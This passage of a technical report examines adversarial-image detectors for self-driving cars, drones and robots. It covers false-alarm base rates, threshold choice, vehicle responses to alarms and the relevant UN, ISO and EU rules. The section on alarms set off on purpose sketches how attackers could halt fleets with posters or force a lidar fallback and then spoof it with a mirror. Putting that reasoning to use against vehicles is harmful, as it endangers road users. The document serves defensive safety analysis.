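Nearly every frame a vehicle records is clean, so even a detector that withstands attackers who know how it works will mostly examine harmless images. Its false alarm rate limits what the vehicle can reasonably do in response to an alarm.

### How many alarms are real

At 20 frames a second, an hour of driving holds 72,000 frames. A false positive rate of 1% therefore gives 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds. The chance that a given alarm is real also depends on how common attacks are:

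share of alarms that are real = π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f)

Here π is the share of frames under attack, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Nobody knows π for public roads. Suppose it is one in a million and the detector catches 95% of attacked frames. In a million frames, or about 14 hours of driving, it then catches 0.95 attacked frames on average and wrongly flags about 10,000 clean ones, so roughly one alarm in 10,500 is real. The table repeats the calculation for lower false positive rates:

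| False positive rate | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 72 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 7.2 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.0001% | 0.07 | about half |

Published tests are far too small to establish rates like those in the lower rows. In the test by Sahu and colleagues, for example, AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples. Even if the samples were independent, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 0.17%, which would mean about 120 false alarms an hour.

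The samples almost certainly weren't independent. The test has 890 samples for each of the three attacks and 1,780 clean ones. Those numbers fit 445 moments on the route, taken a second apart, each used as a clean sample four times, once after a clean frame and once after each type of attacked frame. Only the samples that follow a clean frame resemble ordinary driving. With 445 of those, the limit rises to 0.67%, or about 480 false alarms an hour, and the whole test covers less than seven and a half minutes of driving.

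CyberDet, the rival detector in the same test, mislabelled 2.5% of the clean samples as attacks, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour.

To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a developer needs about 3,000 hours of attack-free driving with no false alarms. Carmakers with large test fleets can record that much, but a simulated route of 1,130 metres is far too short.

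### A threshold that ignores how rare attacks are

Kantaros and colleagues chose VisionGuard's threshold at the point on the curve nearest to a perfect detector. That means making this distance as small as possible:

distance = √( (1 − t)² + f² )

Applied to the invented detector from the first section, the rule gives:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged | Distance | False alarms per hour |
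|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 20% | 0.20 | 14,400 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 0.11 | 3,600 |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 0.40 | 360 |

The rule picks the medium threshold however common attacks are, because it gives a percentage point of false-alarm rate the same weight as a percentage point of miss rate. If one frame in a million is under attack, an extra percentage point of false-alarm rate adds about 10,000 false alarms per million frames, while an extra percentage point of miss rate adds an average of 0.01 missed frames.

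A better rule minimises the expected cost per frame:

π·(1 − t)·(cost of a missed attack) + (1 − π)·f·(cost of a false alarm)

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches another 30% of attacked frames but also flags another 4.5% of clean ones. If one frame in a million is attacked, this is worthwhile only when a missed attack does at least 0.045 / (0.000001 × 0.30) = 150,000 times as much harm as a false alarm.

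Whether 150,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. They may well be acceptable for catching one attack that could kill somebody if the car only skips a frame it could do without, but certainly not if it brakes hard each time. So it makes little sense to choose a threshold before choosing the response. A car can also apply several thresholds to the same suspicion score, with a low one for skipping a frame and a much higher one for stopping.

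### Counting episodes instead of frames

Passengers notice false alarms as episodes, each of which can span many frames. The 720 frames wrongly flagged in an hour could be 720 separate false alarms or a single 36-second episode caused by low sun. Attacks also come in episodes. If each lasts 3 seconds, or 60 frames, then one attacked frame in a million means one attack in about 830 hours of driving.

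A vehicle can be set to react only when three frames in a row are flagged, as in Chai and colleagues' detector. A detector that catches 95% of attacked frames will almost certainly flag three in a row during a 60-frame attack. If its errors on clean frames are independent, a 1% false positive rate produces three false flags in a row about once every 14 hours. That makes 60 false alarms for every attack, so one alarm in 61 is real, compared with one in 10,500 when the vehicle reacts to every flagged frame.

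Now suppose the errors come in runs of 20 frames. The same 720 flagged frames then form 36 runs an hour, and the three-frame rule removes none of them. That leaves 30,000 false alarms for every attack, which is worse than the figure for single frames.

Real detectors probably fall between these cases, since errors on neighbouring frames were related in the sign videos used to test voting across frames. Developers need to know the number of false episodes per hour, measured on long continuous recordings. AD²'s test can't measure this because its samples are a second apart. Even the optimistic rate of one false alarm in 14 hours would mean about 720 false alarms a day for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

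### Skipping a frame or trusting the camera less

The mildest response is to discard the flagged frame and rely on the tracker's predictions until the next frame. Losing one frame in a hundred to false alarms should hardly matter.

Discarding flagged frames becomes dangerous when the alarm persists, because after a second a car at 34 mph has driven 15 metres on old information. It is also dangerous when the detector flags something real, such as a cyclist's patterned jacket, because the car then discards every frame in which the cyclist appears. A more careful version might let the car use a flagged frame to add an obstacle, but not to remove one or raise the speed limit, although fake obstacles would still make the car brake.

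The vehicle can instead keep the frame and give it less weight. Suppose the camera puts an obstacle at 30 metres and the lidar puts it at 20. A standard way to combine the two is to weight each reading by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error:

combined distance = (30/σ_c² + 20/σ_l²) / (1/σ_c² + 1/σ_l²)

If the software assumes an error of 1 metre for both the camera and the lidar, the combined estimate is 25 metres. If an alarm makes the software raise the camera's assumed error to 5 metres, the estimate drops to 20.4 metres, close to the lidar's reading. A false alarm does little harm here, provided the lidar is right.

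This works only for things that another sensor also measures, so it doesn't help with the colour of a traffic light. A network that combines the sensors internally may not have such a setting. TransFuser, for example, still failed under continuous blur even though its lidar was intact.

Antonante and colleagues argue that faults differ in severity, so a vehicle that can identify the failing component can match its response to the fault. A misread advertisement, for example, needs no response. An alarm about a whole frame, such as AD²'s, doesn't let the vehicle tell serious faults from harmless ones.

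### Slowing down

With the same brakes as before, slowing from 15 to 10 metres per second cuts a car's stopping distance from 18.75 to 8.3 metres. The car can then capture more frames before it has to brake, and get close enough to the sign that a patch may stop working.

The danger comes from behind. If the following driver copies the car's braking after a delay τ, the gap between them shrinks by

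lost gap = (reduction in speed) × τ

If the driver behind starts braking 1.5 seconds after the vehicle does, and brakes equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by 4.5 metres when the vehicle slows by 3 metres per second and by 22.5 metres when it stops from 15 metres per second. A driver following at 20 metres would hit the stopping vehicle unless they braked harder than it did. Gentle slowing is therefore tolerable as a frequent response to alarms, unlike an emergency stop.

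Interfuser ran out of time in its run without an attack because it stopped needlessly, which is slight evidence of the harm excessive caution can do. But the run doesn't show how human drivers would have reacted to the stops.

### Handing over to a person

A person must supervise a driver-assistance system at all times. Under the UN rules for these systems, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, only automated driving systems may let the driver disengage from driving. An alarm in a driver-assistance car therefore goes to someone who should already be watching the road.

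Responding to an alarm is harder for automated systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation of the new UN rules by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes features that need a fallback user, who takes over on request, from features that don't. If a feature needs a fallback user, the system must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state such as standing still.

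The user often has little time to take over. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second raises an alarm 40 metres before a stop line. It needs the last 18.75 metres for braking, so the user has 1.4 seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the pedal. The warning "the camera image may be manipulated" also gives them no indication that they need to stop for a sign. On a motorway at 30 metres per second, a ten-second handover uses up 300 metres. A handover suits a lasting problem on an open road, such as a dirty lens, far better than a sticker on the next sign.

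Regulators are still working on the details of how a vehicle should hand control to its user. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulators' documents, describes proposals that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council made in autumn 2026. Under these proposals, the system would withdraw its control gradually and could take it back if the car became unsafe. The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls, and the vehicle would suspend any films or games it had provided. If there was too little time for a handover, the system would have to go straight to a mitigated risk condition. This would rule out handover as a response to most attacks on nearby signs.

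Frequent false alarms would also make this response less effective, because a person who has taken over seven times in an hour for no reason will probably be slower to take over the next time.

A driverless vehicle can call someone in a control room for help. A UK paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs distinguishes remote assistance, where a person supplies information while the system continues to drive, from remote driving. Faint noise that fools a network would not fool a remote helper, who could confirm that there is a stop sign. But a helper who sees only the vehicle's cameras can see nothing in frames that a pulsing lamp has turned black.

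### Stopping and landing

Stopping is the natural last resort for a car, but its safety depends on where the car stops. A stationary car just past a bend, in a tunnel or on a level crossing may be in more danger than one that kept driving with a camera that might be unreliable. Pulling over is safer, but the car has to find the edge of the road, possibly with the same camera whose images triggered the alarm.

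Authorities may not learn how often this goes wrong. *ADS* (2026), an April proposal from the engineering association SAE, pointed out that the draft UN rules required no report when a vehicle reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place or got into conflicts with other traffic on the way there.

The car also needs a way to end the alarm. If it stops in front of the poster that set off the detector, every new frame contains the poster, so the alarm never clears. The open questions listed in a UK paper from September 2026 include whether a driving feature should be switched off after such a stop and what obligations follow.

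A drone cannot just stop, because hovering drains the battery and requires a reliable position estimate, which some small drones get from a camera. Landing requires a free spot, which the drone may also have to find by camera. Burbano and colleagues' signs made simulated drones choose the wrong roof at this step, so an immediate landing could deliver the drone to the attacker. Climbing and returning along the route already flown seems better if satellite navigation works. A small wheeled robot is the easiest case because it can usually stop with little risk to anyone, except perhaps in a doorway or on a pedestrian crossing.

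### Alarms set off on purpose

Any response that stops the vehicle also gives attackers a new way to stop it. They no longer have to fool the driving network. A sticker that evades a detector has to produce the wrong label and keep the suspicion score s below the threshold τ. Someone who wants an alarm needs only

s(x) > τ

which is a much easier problem. The image can be as conspicuous as they like, and the driving network may read it correctly. An old patch from a published paper might be enough, because developers train detectors to recognise those.

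A more accurate detector doesn't solve this, because the patch on the poster is real and the alarm counts as a true positive even if the patch has no effect on the driving. If every alarm triggered an automatic stop, even a perfect detector would halt every passing car for as long as the poster hung there.

People can already stop a cautious car by stepping in front of it, but a poster is worse because it works unattended and can stop many cars in one place. An attacker might also want to trigger a particular fallback rather than a halt. For example, they could set off a camera alarm so that the car relies on its lidar, then deceive the lidar with a mirror. They could also repeat harmless alarms until the operator raises the threshold or switches the detector off.

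The remedy has to come mostly from how the vehicle responds to an alarm. If the detector can locate the patch, the vehicle can ignore that part of the picture and drive on. Methods that recover the right answer, such as PatchCleanser and AdROD, give the vehicle less reason to stop. A car could also pass the suspicious place slowly, using its map and other sensors, and report the location so that the operator can have the poster removed. Each of these responses weakens protection somewhat against a real and harmful attack, and none works for a car with one camera and no map.

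Attackers may be able to halt a fleet without using an image. The UK's *UN R155* (2026), a presentation to UN cybersecurity experts, notes that the rules on automated driving permit remote termination, which means disabling the driving system from outside. If criminals break into the computers of an automated taxi company, its vehicles could receive unauthorized requests. According to the presentation, the UN's cybersecurity regulation covers risks from a carmaker's suppliers but doesn't define how to manage risks from its customers, such as taxi operators.

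### The UN regulation on cybersecurity

That regulation, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), imposes the clearest existing duty to detect attacks on vehicles. It comes from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules. A manufacturer must take measures to "detect and prevent cyber-attacks" against each vehicle type and be able to analyse attempted and successful attacks afterwards. It must also monitor vehicles on the road and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

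Whether a sticker on a stop sign is a cyber-attack in this sense is doubtful. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a stop sign is neither. Its annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider. These are the closest entries for the ways of altering an image:

| Alteration | Closest threat listed | Mitigation listed |
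|---|---|---|
| Malware that changes pixels | Malicious software | Access control |
| Light, sound or electromagnetic signals | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls for systems with remote access |
| Sticker on the lens | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Preventing and detecting unauthorized access |
| Sticker, patch or text in the scene | None | None |

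Even the closer matches in the annex are loose. Its example of manipulated sensor information is a magnet held to a gearbox sensor, and access control does not stop an attack that uses a loudspeaker. The annex does suggest comparing data from different sources to defend against manipulated sensors, but it lists this measure under threats such as falsified mileage.

Despite the gap in the last row, manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk" and find another mitigation if a listed one isn't sufficient. An approval authority could use these clauses to ask how a car handles altered signs, but it could not point to an explicit requirement to screen images.

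The duty to analyse attempted attacks may be more useful than the duty to detect them. A detector that raises too many false alarms to control the brakes could still flag frames to save. Investigators would then have the images they need to tell an attack from an ordinary error, and over time they could use the records to make a first estimate of how common attacks are.

### Industry standards

A footnote in Regulation 155 lists ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448 as examples of standards the authority's assessors should know, but it does not make either compulsory.

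ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, sets out how to analyse threats and manage their risks throughout a vehicle's life, without prescribing a particular technology. A manufacturer that identifies adversarial patches as a serious threat has to deal with them, but does not have to use a detector.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera network misreading an unusual scene. Antonante and colleagues describe it as mainly about unexpected operating conditions, with high-level advice on development. A stickered sign doesn't fit neatly into either of the two standards, because an attacker causes the failure but it looks like an ordinary misreading. ISO/PAS 8800 also approaches the problem as one of safety, covering AI components in road vehicles and errors in their outputs.

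UL 4600, a standard for highly automated vehicles, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Antonante and colleagues note that it, too, lets developers choose the technology.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers need audited safety management, credible tests and continuous monitoring after the sale. The vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

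UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but the draft Regulation 185 will take longer. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be considered adopted and will enter into force at the end of January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as the United States that use a different system. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that each country must then start its own process to bring such a text into national law.

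The UN rules on automated driving work mostly through general obligations, and none of the main duties that UN News lists is specifically about manipulated images. According to a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. A manufacturer that included a detector in its safety case would have to defend the detector's false alarm rate as well as its detection rate.

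The response to an alarm gets more attention. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in June, would require manufacturers to describe how a driving feature responds to failures, for instance through fallback operation, redundancy, different kinds of systems or the removal of functions. That description would cover manipulated camera images if they were treated as failures, but a network that confidently misreads a sign does not signal a failure, so something else would have to detect it.

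End-to-end systems may get additional rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has proposed identifying the issues these systems raise, including the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through manufacturers' internal processes, which would avoid product-specific tests. This approach is unlikely to produce a common test for adversarial images. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027. The guidance's possible chapters cover topics such as remote assistance and safety cases, but none is specifically about cybersecurity.

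### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring detectors for adversarial images. It obliges developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

But it does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. They fall under the EU's vehicle legislation, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components under that legislation. The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, are based on the same legislation, so a duty for cars to detect adversarial images would probably come from a revision of those rules. The phrase "where appropriate" would allow the argument that a given car doesn't need a detector.

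Much of this road regulation doesn't apply to small robots and drones, which have the least computing power to run a detector. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's expert groups see delivery robots and urban shuttles as possible candidates for a category of their own. Drones come under aviation law.
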